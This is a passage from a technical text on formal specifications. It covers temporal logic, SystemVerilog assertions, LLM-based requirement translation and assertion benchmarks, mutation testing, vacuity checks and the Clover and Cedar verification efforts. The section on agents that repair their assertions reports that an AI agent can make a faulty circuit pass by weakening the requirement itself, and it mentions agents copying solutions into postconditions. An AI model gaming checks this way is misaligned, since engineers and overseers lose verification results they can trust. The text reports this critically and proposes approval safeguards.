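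Even a partial specification can expose bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code, had an AI model formalise one of Anthropic's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a real success, but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct, because the proofs cover only the formal model of the code and the properties that somebody chose.

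It is easy to specify too few properties. Livshits recommends property-based testing, in which a tool checks a general rule on thousands of random inputs, and illustrates it with a test for a sorting function. The test checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns the empty list would pass. He presents this test as an improvement on two conventional ones, which compare the results for two short lists with the right answers, but the empty-list function would fail those.

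## Turning written requirements into temporal logic and hardware assertions

The contracts for sorting and refunds describe what a function returns when it finishes. A circuit or an operating system is meant to keep running, so many of its requirements concern the order and timing of events. For example, every request must get an answer, and two processes must never hold the same resource at once. Tokeneer's most important security property was of this kind, so Z could not express it. Temporal logic can express such properties, and hardware engineers usually write them as SystemVerilog assertions (SVAs). These formulas often fit on one line but are easy to get slightly wrong.

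### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes an endless sequence of states, one for each step in time. At each step, every basic statement, such as "process 1 is asking for the printer", is either true or false. LTL combines these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds operators that refer to later steps. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, use the standard definitions, which come to this:

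| Formula | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` | next | p is true at the following step |
| `F p` | eventually | p is true at this step or some later one |
| `G p` | always | p is true at this step and every later one |
| `p U q` | until | q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that |

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step, so most requirements begin with `G`. Suppose two processes share a printer. Let `r1` mean that process 1 asks to print, and let `g1` and `g2` mean that process 1 or process 2 has permission:

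```
G (r1 -> F g1)    whenever process 1 asks, it eventually gets permission
G !(g1 & g2)      the two never have permission at the same time
```

Operators can also be nested. `G F p` means that p is true infinitely often, while `F G p` means that p is always true from some point on.

The formula may look quite different from the English. One expert who wrote test sentences for Cosler and colleagues translated "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand" as `(F b) -> (!b U (a & !b))`. The sentence refers back from b to a, but the four operators refer only to the present and the future. The formula therefore requires b to stay false until a step where a is true and b is still false.

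### One requirement and its readings

Take the requirement "every request is acknowledged within three cycles", where a cycle is one tick of the circuit's clock. With `req` and `ack` as the signals for requests and acknowledgements, a natural LTL version is:

```
G (req -> (X ack | X X ack | X X X ack))
```

The usual SVA looks like this:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
    req |-> ##[1:3] ack);
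```

`@(posedge clk)` makes the tool read the signals each time the clock rises. `|->` is an implication, so whenever `req` is on, the right-hand side must hold. `##[1:3] ack` means that `ack` must be on after one, two or three cycles, and `disable iff (reset)` cancels the check if the circuit resets. The tool starts a new check in every cycle, so the assertion doesn't need a `G`.

Both versions depend on assumptions that the sentence doesn't state, even though they look right. For example, `##[1:3]` doesn't count an acknowledgement in the same cycle as the request, so a circuit that responds immediately can fail the check. `##[0:3]` would allow it, and so would `##[0:2]`, which fits if the request's own cycle counts as the first of the three.

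Such differences are common. For the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", another expert meant `G (a -> (b | X b))`, where b holds at this step or the next. Cosler and colleagues' translation tool produced `G (a -> X X b)`, where b holds exactly two steps later. Other readers might think b must hold at both of the next two steps.

The sentence also leaves open whether one acknowledgement may answer two requests:

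| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req` | on | on | off | off | off |
| `ack` | off | off | on | off | off |

Each request has an acknowledgement within three cycles, so both formulas hold. But if the requests asked for different data, one of them got no answer. To exclude this, the signals could carry numbers that match each acknowledgement to its request, or the engineer could add code that counts requests and acknowledgements. Somebody also has to decide whether a request signal that stays on for two cycles is two requests or one long one. Neither formula forbids an acknowledgement without a request, so a circuit that leaves `ack` on permanently would pass, much as the empty list passed the first sorting contract.

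The two versions differ in what a reset does. In the SVA, a reset one cycle after a request cancels the check, so the request never needs an answer. That is fine if the part that sent the request also resets, but otherwise it may wait forever. The LTL formula makes no exception for resets. To match the SVA, it would have to be:

```
G ((req & !reset) ->
     X (ack | reset | X (ack | reset | X (ack | reset))))
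```

Even if the questions about the same cycle, shared acknowledgements and resets each have only two answers, the original sentence has eight possible specifications. A proof tool will work with any of them. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from circuit design. "Preserve throughput" can mean one transfer per cycle in steady operation, a minimum average rate under bursty traffic, or a limit on delay. An AI assistant may choose the wrong meaning and use it for both the code and the tests, so the tests don't reveal the mistake.

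### Templates, partial translations and trained models

The oldest remedy is to restrict the English used in requirements. Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which consists of a few sentence patterns. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state, "if … then" an unwanted situation, and "where" an optional feature. The example becomes "When a request arrives, the arbiter shall acknowledge it within three cycles." This is still English, but it separates the trigger from the response and names the responsible component.

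NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) turns written requirements into temporal logic formulas. A user writes a sentence such as "upon req the arbiter shall within 3 ticks satisfy ack", and FRET splits it into fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response. It then looks up the formula template for that combination of fields and inserts the names from the sentence.

The same sentence always gives the same formula, and the tool defines whether "within" includes the current step, but the author still has to know such definitions. There is no field for specifying whether two requests may share an acknowledgement, and the formula covers resets only if the author thinks of them. Somebody also has to rewrite existing documents to fit the patterns.

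The tool nl2spec accepts ordinary sentences and lets the user correct the translation piece by piece:

1. The user enters a sentence. The tool adds it to a prompt that explains the LTL operators and contains two worked examples.
2. A language model returns a formula together with partial translations, which pair a phrase with a piece of the formula. For instance, it might pair "do not hold at the same time" with `!(g0 & g1)`.
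3. The tool runs the model several times and shows how often the runs agreed.
4. The user edits, adds or deletes partial translations, and the model translates the sentence again with these as given.
5. This continues until the user approves the formula.

Cosler and colleagues tested the tool on 36 sentences from five experts, who had tried to make them hard to translate. Codex, an early OpenAI model, got 16 right at first, or 44.4%. For example, it translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as `G (a & b)`, which requires both to be true all the time. Correcting the translation of "b holds as well" fixed the whole formula. After up to three rounds of translation, 31 were correct, or 86.1%. But the researchers knew which formula each expert had intended. An ordinary user would have to notice mistakes without that help, and people often misread LTL.

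Another approach is to train a model specifically for translation. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) built a collection of 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and used it to train versions of the T5 language model. They replaced the specific statements with placeholders, so "If the door opens, the alarm eventually sounds" would become "if prop_1, then eventually prop_2". This lets the model learn the logical structure separately from the subject matter. Another step then has to match each placeholder to the right statement.

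A parser can also reject a malformed formula so that the model can try again. Checking the meaning is harder because a computer can compare a formula only with another formula. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to translate the model's formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm the translation before software builds a controller from the formula. Because the rules are fixed, the translation can't obscure a mistake in the formula, as a second model's free paraphrase might. The English can be clumsy, however, especially for long formulas.

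### How often LTL translations are right

Older tests made translation look nearly solved. *VLTL-Bench*, introduced in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), uses only 43 basic sentence and formula patterns. Bayat and colleagues report that earlier work reached about 95% to 100% accuracy on it with placeholders.

A more varied test used randomly generated formulas of different sizes. A program discarded those that were trivial, impossible to satisfy or equivalent to an earlier one. This left 897 formulas, and adding 578 rewritten versions brought the total to 1,475. Fixed rules turned each formula into an English sentence, and three language models each paraphrased it, giving 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. A translation back into logic counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

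| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas grew and as temporal operators became more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence mattered much less.

These results probably understate how well models translate typical requirements. The request formula has 14 parts and at most four nested temporal operators, while the largest formulas in the test have 80 parts and up to nine nested operators. The prompt also asked for the formula alone, so the models could not use a tool to check their work. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty. People reviewed the ones that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by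 more than nine percentage points.

But placeholders make the task easier. When Bayat and colleagues replaced them with instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct formulas for 48.4% of the instructions. The later steps were far more reliable. The software found a controller for 97.3% of the correct formulas it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

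*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also shows how hard it is to connect words to a project's own names. Its system, which must use propositions defined for each project, produced an equivalent formula in 27.8% of cases, compared with 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.7% for GPT-4o, both given five examples. The general models often used names that did not exist. Those models are old, but newer ones still need information that links "the pump is running" to `p_state = 2`.

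Tests on requirements from real projects are scarcer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a comparison of six models on just 15 sentences from PURE, a collection of requirements documents. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan) reviews some industrial results. Req2Spec turned 71% of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch into formal specifications. On electricity-grid requirements, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 achieved F1 scores of 79% to 94% (F1 combines precision and recall). The review lists the lack of standard datasets among the main obstacles. Without them, it's hard to tell whether one system is better than another or was tested on easier sentences.

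### What an assertion generator receives

Hardware offers a larger market for such translations because a mistake in a finished chip is expensive to fix. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of custom-chip projects reported success with their first silicon. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of projects that use assertions write them as SystemVerilog Assertions (SVAs).

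An assertion generator may receive up to three kinds of input:

| Input | What it contributes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification document | The intended behaviour | The text may be vague, or use names that the circuit doesn't have |
| Signal names | The names that the assertion must use | Names alone don't define the behaviour |
| Circuit code | Exact signals and cycle-by-cycle timing | The code may contain the bug that the assertion should catch |

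The circuit code is usually written at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between registers in each clock cycle. AssertLLM, an early assertion generator, worked mainly from the specification document. In separate steps, it analysed the specification, matched its concepts to signals, and wrote the assertions. It could also process timing diagrams, which often contain details missing from the text.

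*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) reports small experiments with documents that are vague or use different names from the circuit. In one, a model wrote 20 assertions from the specification of a 4-bit adder, and four of them used a signal called `tmp`, which appeared in the document but not in the circuit. A tool may still report such an assertion as proved because its condition never arises.

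The researchers then had the specification rewritten in two vaguer versions. The model wrote 15 assertions from the moderately vague version and eight from the very vague one. The tool proved all of them, but the first set covered only 15.9% of the design and the second only 7.5%.

### How researchers score assertions

The easiest way to check an assertion is to see whether a tool accepts its syntax. A stronger check is whether a model checker, which explores the circuit's reachable states, can prove the assertion on a circuit believed to be correct. This rules out assertions that are false for that circuit, but trivial assertions still pass.

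If an expert has already written a reference assertion, a tool can test whether the two mean the same thing. It assumes the reference and tries to prove the candidate, then does the reverse. Suppose the reference requires an acknowledgement one to three cycles after each request:

| Acknowledgement allowed by the candidate | Does the reference imply it? | Does it imply the reference? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
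| 1 to 3 cycles later, in different syntax | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| 0 to 3 cycles later | Yes | No | Too weak |
| 1 to 2 cycles later | No | Yes | Too strong |
| 0 to 2 cycles later | No | No | Wrong in both directions |

A candidate assertion is incomplete if it is weaker than the reference and unsound if it is stronger. Comparing their text is not enough to determine this, because equivalent assertions can be written differently. For example, `req |=> ##[0:2] ack` is equivalent to `req |-> ##[1:3] ack` because `|=>` starts counting one cycle later than `|->`.

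*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early study to use this test, and it found almost no correlation between textual similarity and logical equivalence. Its benchmark has three parts. The first contains 79 expert-written assertions for common components such as queues and counters, each with an English description. The second has 300 randomly generated assertions with descriptions by a language model. In the third, models must propose assertions for 192 synthetic circuits without a description.

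GPT-4o wrote assertions with acceptable syntax for 91.1% of the expert tasks, but only 45.6% of its assertions were equivalent to the reference. Kang and colleagues also gave partial credit if GPT-4o's assertion implied the reference or the reference implied it, which raised the score to 58.2%.

An assertion that can never fail can still earn partial credit. One requirement for a queue was that after every write, data is eventually read out. The expert wrote `wr_push |-> strong(##[0:$] rd_pop)`, where `$` means no time limit. GPT-4o wrote `wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`, which changes the earliest allowed cycle and, more seriously, omits `strong`. Without `strong`, an unfinished wait doesn't count as a failure, so the assertion holds even for a queue that never releases any data. It earned partial credit because the expert's assertion implies it, as any assertion would.

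### Newer models and harder tests

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, report how often newer models find an equivalent assertion at the first attempt:

| Model | 79 expert assertions | 300 generated assertions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| CodeV-SVA-14B, a specialised model | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Small specialised model trained by Zou and colleagues | 78.8% | 87.0% |

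GPT-4o does much better here than in the original test, so part of the apparent progress since 2024 comes from a different model version or testing procedure. The expert set is also too small to distinguish reliably between the best models.

Zou and colleagues used a checker to train their model. For each description, the model writes several assertions, and an open-source tool checks whether each one implies the reference assertion and whether the reference implies it. Training ignores assertions unrelated to the reference. The researchers chose the other weights by judgement, giving equivalent assertions 1, weaker ones 0.6 and stronger ones 0.4. A larger model supplies word-by-word corrections. Preferring a weak assertion to a strong one may be sensible in training, but the weak one is harder to notice in use.

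Timing also counts for less in the scores than one might expect. Of the 79 expert assertions, 62 contain no temporal operators, and only six concern a limited delay or a simple implication. Of the 300 generated assertions, 111 involve time, and the overall results imply that the new model got about 77% of these right, compared with 92.6% of the others. So requirements like the request example are still harder for these models than conditions on a single cycle.

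In all these tasks, somebody has already decided what to check. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to an engineer's job, because the model has to decide which assertions the design needs. The benchmark contains 83 complete designs, averaging 2,888 lines of code, and the model receives only a cleaned-up specification document.

The evaluation used 20 faulty copies of each circuit, each with one small deliberate error. For each copy, it checked whether any assertion that holds for the correct circuit fails on the copy.

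| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proved on the correct circuit, per design | Errors caught in one run | Errors caught by three runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9% | 13 of 22 | 9.2% | 15.3% |

Even the best model missed nearly nine out of ten errors in a single run. Most of the proved assertions were true, but together they were too weak. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the assertions' signals were connected to 65.7% of the circuit logic, but the proofs depended on only 23.3% of it. Three runs caught noticeably more errors than one, and newer models may well do better.

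Reported figures for specialised systems are much higher on other tests. *ChatSVA* (2026) describes a system that uses separately trained models for different stages of the work. It produced about 140 assertions per design, and 96.1% passed the proof check. By the paper's measure, the assertions covered 82.5% of the functionality, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4o on its own. AssertLLM2 used different measures and designs, so the percentages can't show which system would catch more errors.

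Results for a single system can vary just as much. Beg and colleagues cite 89% correct assertions for AssertLLM. When Mali and Karfa ran it on a UART, a common component for serial communication, only 29 of its 249 assertions (11.6%) were proved.

### Assertions copied from a faulty circuit

Giving the model the circuit code helps with names and timing, but it can defeat the purpose. The adder that Mali and Karfa used is a good example. It adds two binary numbers one digit at a time, and for each digit it has to decide whether to carry a one to the next. With `A` and `B` as the two digits and `C` as the carry from the previous position, the correct rule and a faulty one are:

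```
correct:  (A & B) | (B & C) | (A & C)
faulty:   (A & B) | ((B & C) & (A & C))
```

The correct circuit carries a one if at least two of the three inputs are one. The second half of the faulty rule is true only if all three are one, and `A & B` is already true in that case, so the rule reduces to `A & B`. The faulty circuit loses a carry whenever a carry arrives and only one of the two digits is one, so it returns 0 instead of 4 for 3 + 1.

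A model that reads the faulty code may write an assertion that the carry equals `A & B`. The tool will prove this assertion on the faulty circuit, so the engineer will see a successful proof instead of a bug report. Mali and Karfa had a model write 14 assertions from the faulty code, and only five of them held on the correct adder. Some of the other nine may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the fault.

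The third part of FVEval, where models see only the circuit, rewards such copying. In one task, the code sends a state machine from state S2 to S0, S1 or S3. GPT-4o wrote an assertion that the state after S2 is S0, S1 or S3, and this counted as correct because the tool proved it. The assertion could help detect unintended changes later, but it can't show whether the machine should ever go from S2 to S3.

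Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) report in *From Language to Logic* that their agent ProofLoop, which uses a proof tool's results to revise its assertions, reached 82.0% functional correctness on these circuits. In 2024, GPT-4o's first attempts succeeded for 10.4% of the data-processing circuits and 37.3% of the state machines. ProofLoop's result is a large improvement, but only in writing provable assertions.

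Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between assertions derived from the document, which are more independent of the circuit's mistakes, and assertions derived from the code, which fit its signals and timing better. A compromise is to take the behaviour from the document and only the names from the code. Similarly, the system in *AssertGen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first extracts verification goals from the specification, then connects them to signals in the circuit.

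Faulty code can still mislead a model that has the specification. In a second test, Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification together with a circuit containing five errors. For some designs, such as a small encryption circuit, this helped the model find the errors, apparently because it detected where the code and specification disagreed. For larger designs, including a processor, it caught far fewer errors than when it was given a correct circuit. Wu and colleagues think the model followed the faulty circuit's behaviour.

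*CHARGE* (2026) points out that security requirements often have no formal specification, so the only source for them is the circuit, which may itself be faulty. Its approach adds knowledge from CWE, a public catalogue of common kinds of weakness.

### When an agent repairs its assertions

Several agents now do the whole sequence of tasks. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) describes Saarthi, which reads the circuit and its specification, then writes a verification plan. Other agents turn each plan item into SVAs and run a commercial proof tool. If the tool finds a counterexample, the agents try to repair the problem. They can also add assertions for parts of the design that existing assertions miss.

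Feedback of this kind produces more proved assertions. On the UART, the tool proved 107 of the 276 assertions from SANGAM, which revises them in response to the tool's reports, compared with 27 and 29 for two systems that don't. But when the circuit is wrong, the agent, like Jain and colleagues' F* agent, can get its proof by changing the requirement. In the request example, it could change `##[1:3]` to `##[1:4]` after finding that the circuit sometimes takes four cycles.

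Wang thinks an agent is especially dangerous when it keeps changing its own test until the circuit passes. He proposes treating any change to an accepted requirement as a new version that needs separate approval. The agent could revise assertions freely while drafting them, but after approval it would have to report a counterexample rather than revise the assertion.

Companies are already selling such agents. Wang lists Cadence's ChipStack, Siemens's agents for planning and debugging, and an announcement by Synopsys that work in one selected process, which ends with validated circuit code, was up to fifty times faster. He warns against comparing or multiplying the companies' figures because they are based on different tasks, baselines, and standards for accepting the result.

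## Mechanical tests of whether a specification says enough

A proof tool can show that a circuit satisfies an assertion, but not how many incorrect circuits would also satisfy it. Several automatic tests can show that a specification is too weak, but few can show that it is strong enough.

### Examples to accept and to reject

The simplest test uses inputs with known answers. For the input [3, 1, 3], the sorting contract should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [1, 3], [3, 1, 3] and the empty list. A contract that rejects the right output is unsound, and one that accepts a wrong output is incomplete. The test must include wrong outputs, because a contract with no clauses would pass a test that used only right ones.

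Such a test can be difficult to run. The clause "each number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input" covers infinitely many numbers, so a program can't check them all. In Lean, people have therefore turned each example into a small theorem and tried to prove it. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids these separate proofs by pairing each postcondition with an executable version that returns yes or no. A theorem states that the two versions agree on every valid input. For sorting, the executable version could count only the numbers that occur in either list. The theorem is then easy to prove, since any other number occurs zero times in both.

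Examples that take this little compute to run can serve as a training signal. The team built specifications for 3,037 LeetCode problems and trained two models to write more. A specification received the full reward only if it compiled, classified every example correctly, and satisfied several language models acting as judges. One of the judges' tasks was to catch postconditions that merely restate a solution, like the VERINA formulas that WybeCoder's agents had copied. A restated solution received less reward than a specification that failed the examples.

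| Model | Accepted at first attempt, 300 test problems | Accepted at first attempt, VERINA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| The same model after training | 58.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| The same model after training | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, the best general model tested | 57.7% | 77.8% |

Part of the gain probably comes from learning to write valid Lean in the required format. But two experts read 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the tests had accepted, and confirmed that 90 were correct. The errors in the other ten were all in the part that defines valid inputs.

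For 31 of the 3,037 problems, trying to prove the theorem linking the two versions exposed an error that the examples and the judges had missed. In 19 of these, the error was in the original postcondition, which the examples never run.

Examples can expose only the mistakes they exercise. If no example list contains the same number twice, a contract that lets the program drop duplicates will pass.

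### Five wrong sorting programs

Mutation testing checks the contract against wrong programs instead of wrong outputs. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and puts a small error into each. It then tries to verify every mutant against the unchanged contract. If the verifier rejects a mutant, the contract has "killed" it. If a mutant verifies, the contract may be too weak to exclude that error.

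Here are five wrong sorting programs and what each returns for [3, 1, 3, 2]:

| Program | Output | In order? | Same numbers as the input? | Each number equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the empty list | [] | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts, but drops duplicates | [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always returns the same ordered list | [1, 2, 3, 4] | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts in reverse | [3, 3, 2, 1] | No | Yes | Yes |
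| Sorts everything except the last item | [1, 3, 3, 2] | No | Yes | Yes |

The contract "the output is in order" rejects only the last two programs. Adding the rearrangement clause, shown in the final column, rules out the other three. The F* tutorial's first attempt at that clause, shown in the fourth column, would accept the program that drops duplicates. The rearrangement clause isn't enough on its own, because it accepts the last two programs.

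A contract can reject all five programs and still be incomplete. Suppose it requires the output to be in order, to be as long as the input, and to contain only numbers from the input. The first three programs fail on length or content for some inputs, and the last two fail on order. But a program that fills the output with the smallest number, here [1, 1, 1, 1], meets this contract. Mutation testing finds the weakness only if one of the mutants happens to behave like that.

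### Mutants of real programs

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. The rest are hard to interpret, because many mutants behave exactly like the original. In the array-sum loop, for example, changing `i < n` to `i != n` makes no difference, since `i` starts at 0 and rises by 1. No contract could reject that mutant without also rejecting the correct program.

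One person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files. Of these, 77 revealed real weaknesses in five specifications, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 were unclear. One of the five weak specifications was for inserting a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that left the tree unchanged would have passed.

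*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this inspection by running each surviving mutant alongside the original on generated inputs. If the two outputs differ on some valid input, the contract allows at least two answers, which anyone can confirm by rerunning both programs. One contract in the paper's collection, for a function that counts the rungs missing from a ladder, requires only that the result not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 also verifies against this contract, although the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a climber who can reach one unit at a time.

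The tool can also prove that a contract allows only one output for each input. It writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, and has Dafny try to prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny relies only on the function's contract here, so a successful proof shows that the contract determines the output.

Silva and colleagues applied both methods to 3,910 Dafny functions from two benchmark collections. The tool settled 91.3% automatically, and the team settled the rest with additional work. They found that 587 contracts allowed exactly one output for every valid input, and 3,323 allowed more than one for some input. The benchmarks' own labels were often wrong. A language model had labelled one collection, and 252 of the 359 contracts it called strong in single-function files (70.2%) were weak. People had labelled the other collection, of 218 functions, and 19 of the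 contracts they called strong were weak.

Replacing the whole function body with a default value, such as 0 or an empty list, is a very crude mutation, but it exposed 68.7% of the 431 weak contracts in one sample. The first program in the sorting table is an example. Such programs made up only 0.6% of the mutants, so anyone who can run just one test should probably start with this one.

Weak specifications also turn up in serious projects. Silva and colleagues describe a study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's implementation was written to carry out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. When the study's researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still verified.

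### What a kill rate can hide

A kill rate can overstate or understate the strength of a contract. The verifier may reject a mutant because the old loop invariants no longer fit, even though the contract would allow the mutant's behaviour. Among the functions for which Silva and colleagues' tool found no automatic answer but could calculate a score, 21 had weak contracts and a perfect kill rate. Equivalent mutants lower the rate, and kept 61 of the 72 strong contracts in this group below 100%.

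A contract can allow only one output for each input and still specify the wrong output. "The output is in descending order and is a rearrangement of the input" allows a single answer for each list of whole numbers, but it is useless to someone who wants ascending order. Some good specifications also deliberately allow more than one output. The lean-zip law allows many compressed forms of the same data, so this method would classify it as weak.

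In hardware, mutants can guide the repair of assertions as well as score them. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, put 20 faults at a time into a circuit and return those the assertions miss to a language model, which strengthens the assertions. For six of seven designs, the final assertions caught 90% to 100% of the usable mutants. For a memory controller, they caught only 36.8% even after four rounds. Many of its mutants changed timing in ways that had no visible effect within the number of cycles the tool explored, so the assertions weren't necessarily weak.

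These kill rates are far above those in AssertLLM2, where the best model caught about 12% of errors in one run. But that model saw only the specification document, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model also saw the circuit. Mutation testing treats the original circuit as correct, so for the faulty adder whose carry is `A & B`, an assertion that the carry equals `A & B` would kill every mutant that changes the carry, including one that repairs it. When a bug is already known, a test can avoid this problem by requiring the specification to reject the code as it was before the fix, as Ma and colleagues did when they built SWE-Proof.

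### Vacuity and coverage

The formula `G (req -> F ack)` requires every request to get an acknowledgement eventually. It holds for a circuit in which no request ever arrives, even if the circuit can't acknowledge anything. A specification that holds for such a trivial reason is vacuous.

A model checker can detect this by changing the formula instead of the circuit. It replaces `F ack` with "false", so that the formula means that no request ever arrives. If this also holds, the acknowledgement did not affect whether the original formula held. If the original formula still holds when `req` is replaced with "true", the circuit keeps sending acknowledgements whether or not requests arrive, like the one that leaves `ack` on permanently. This kind of check should also catch GPT-4o's queue assertion without `strong`, because the signal for reading data does not affect whether the assertion holds.

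Vacuous results used to be common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. However, Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users regard some vacuity warnings as meaningless. If a circuit is designed to send regular acknowledgements, for instance, a warning about them doesn't indicate a problem.

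The equivalent problem in a contract is a precondition that no input can meet, which makes every program correct. Silva and colleagues' tool tests for this by adding the line `assert false` and running Dafny again. If Dafny proves that line, the assumptions contradict each other. If Dafny fails to prove it, the precondition is probably satisfiable, but the solver may have stopped before finding a contradiction.

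A specification can be weak without being vacuous. "The output is in order" isn't vacuous, since it rejects two of the five wrong programs, but it accepts the other three. Coverage measures provide further evidence by showing which parts of the code the specification concerns. For example, *SANGAM* (2025) analyzed the coverage of another system's assertions for a timer and found a condition that none of them mentioned, so nothing checked the corresponding branch.

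Coverage results depend on the metric. That other system's assertions reached 92% on toggle coverage, which measures signals switching between 0 and 1, but only 50% on property coverage. Mali and Karfa add that vacuous proofs can inflate coverage figures.

Coverage also predicts strength poorly for software contracts. Silva and colleagues tested ProofPulse, a tool that judges a contract by how much of the code its proof depends on. Of the 805 contracts it classified as strong, 393 were weak. Coverage can't reveal missing code either. If a refund program has no branch for damaged goods, a coverage tool can't report that branch as uncovered.

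### Second versions and translation back into prose

The Princeton chapter's advice to define "in order" twice also works for a whole specification. A second person writes the specification without seeing the first version, and a verifier tries to prove the two equivalent. If the proof fails, the two writers may have read a phrase such as "within three cycles" differently, but a successful proof can't rule out a mistake that both made.

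*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combined this with several similar comparisons. The system starts with a program, its contract and a description in English. Dafny checks the program against the contract. GPT-4 then recreates each of the three from one of the others, and the system compares the new version with the original. It accepts the program only if all six checks succeed. (CLOVER, the tool for finding loop invariants, is unrelated.)

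The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and made wrong versions of each, all of which Dafny could verify. In some they weakened only the contract, and in others they weakened the description to match. The table gives the number of programs out of 60 that each check rejected, when one success in ten attempts was enough to pass:

| Check | Everything correct | Contract weakened | Contract and description weakened |
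|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny verifies the code against the contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New contract from the description | 7 | 60 | 30 |
| New code from the contract | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| New description from the contract | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| New code from the description | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| New description from the code | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| All six together | 8 | 60 | 60 |

The second formal contract was by far the best defence against a weak one. Dafny compared the two contracts exactly, so this check caught every weak contract whose description was still right. When the description had the same gap as the contract, the check caught only half the cases, leaving the rest to the other checks.

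Translating the contract back into prose did much worse. GPT-4 both wrote the new description and judged whether it matched the old one, and it often overlooked missing details. It is easy to mistake "returns a list in order" for "returns the input in order." Even with fixed translation rules like those of Bayat and colleagues, someone has to notice what is missing, and how well people do that is a separate question.

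Recreating the code has a different weakness. If a model sees the contract "the output is in order", it may guess that the author wanted a sort and write one. The new code then matches the old code, and the contract passes even though it doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Sun and colleagues gave the function a neutral name to make guessing harder, but 44 of the 60 weakened contracts still passed this check. A better model might guess correctly more often.

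Clover also rejected nine of 33 suitable programs in an existing human-written collection, and six of those nine programs were wrong. The programs were small and the model is old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between an exact comparison and a model's opinion is likely to matter for longer than these rates.

### Cedar: proving consequences and running the model

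Cedar is an authorization language from Amazon Web Services. Developers use it to write policies about who may do what, for example that interns may not create new task lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the team checked Cedar's specification, which is a Lean program of 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code in Rust. The team first proved properties that anyone would expect of such a system, such as that a matching "forbid" policy always overrides any "permit" and that the order of the policies makes no difference.

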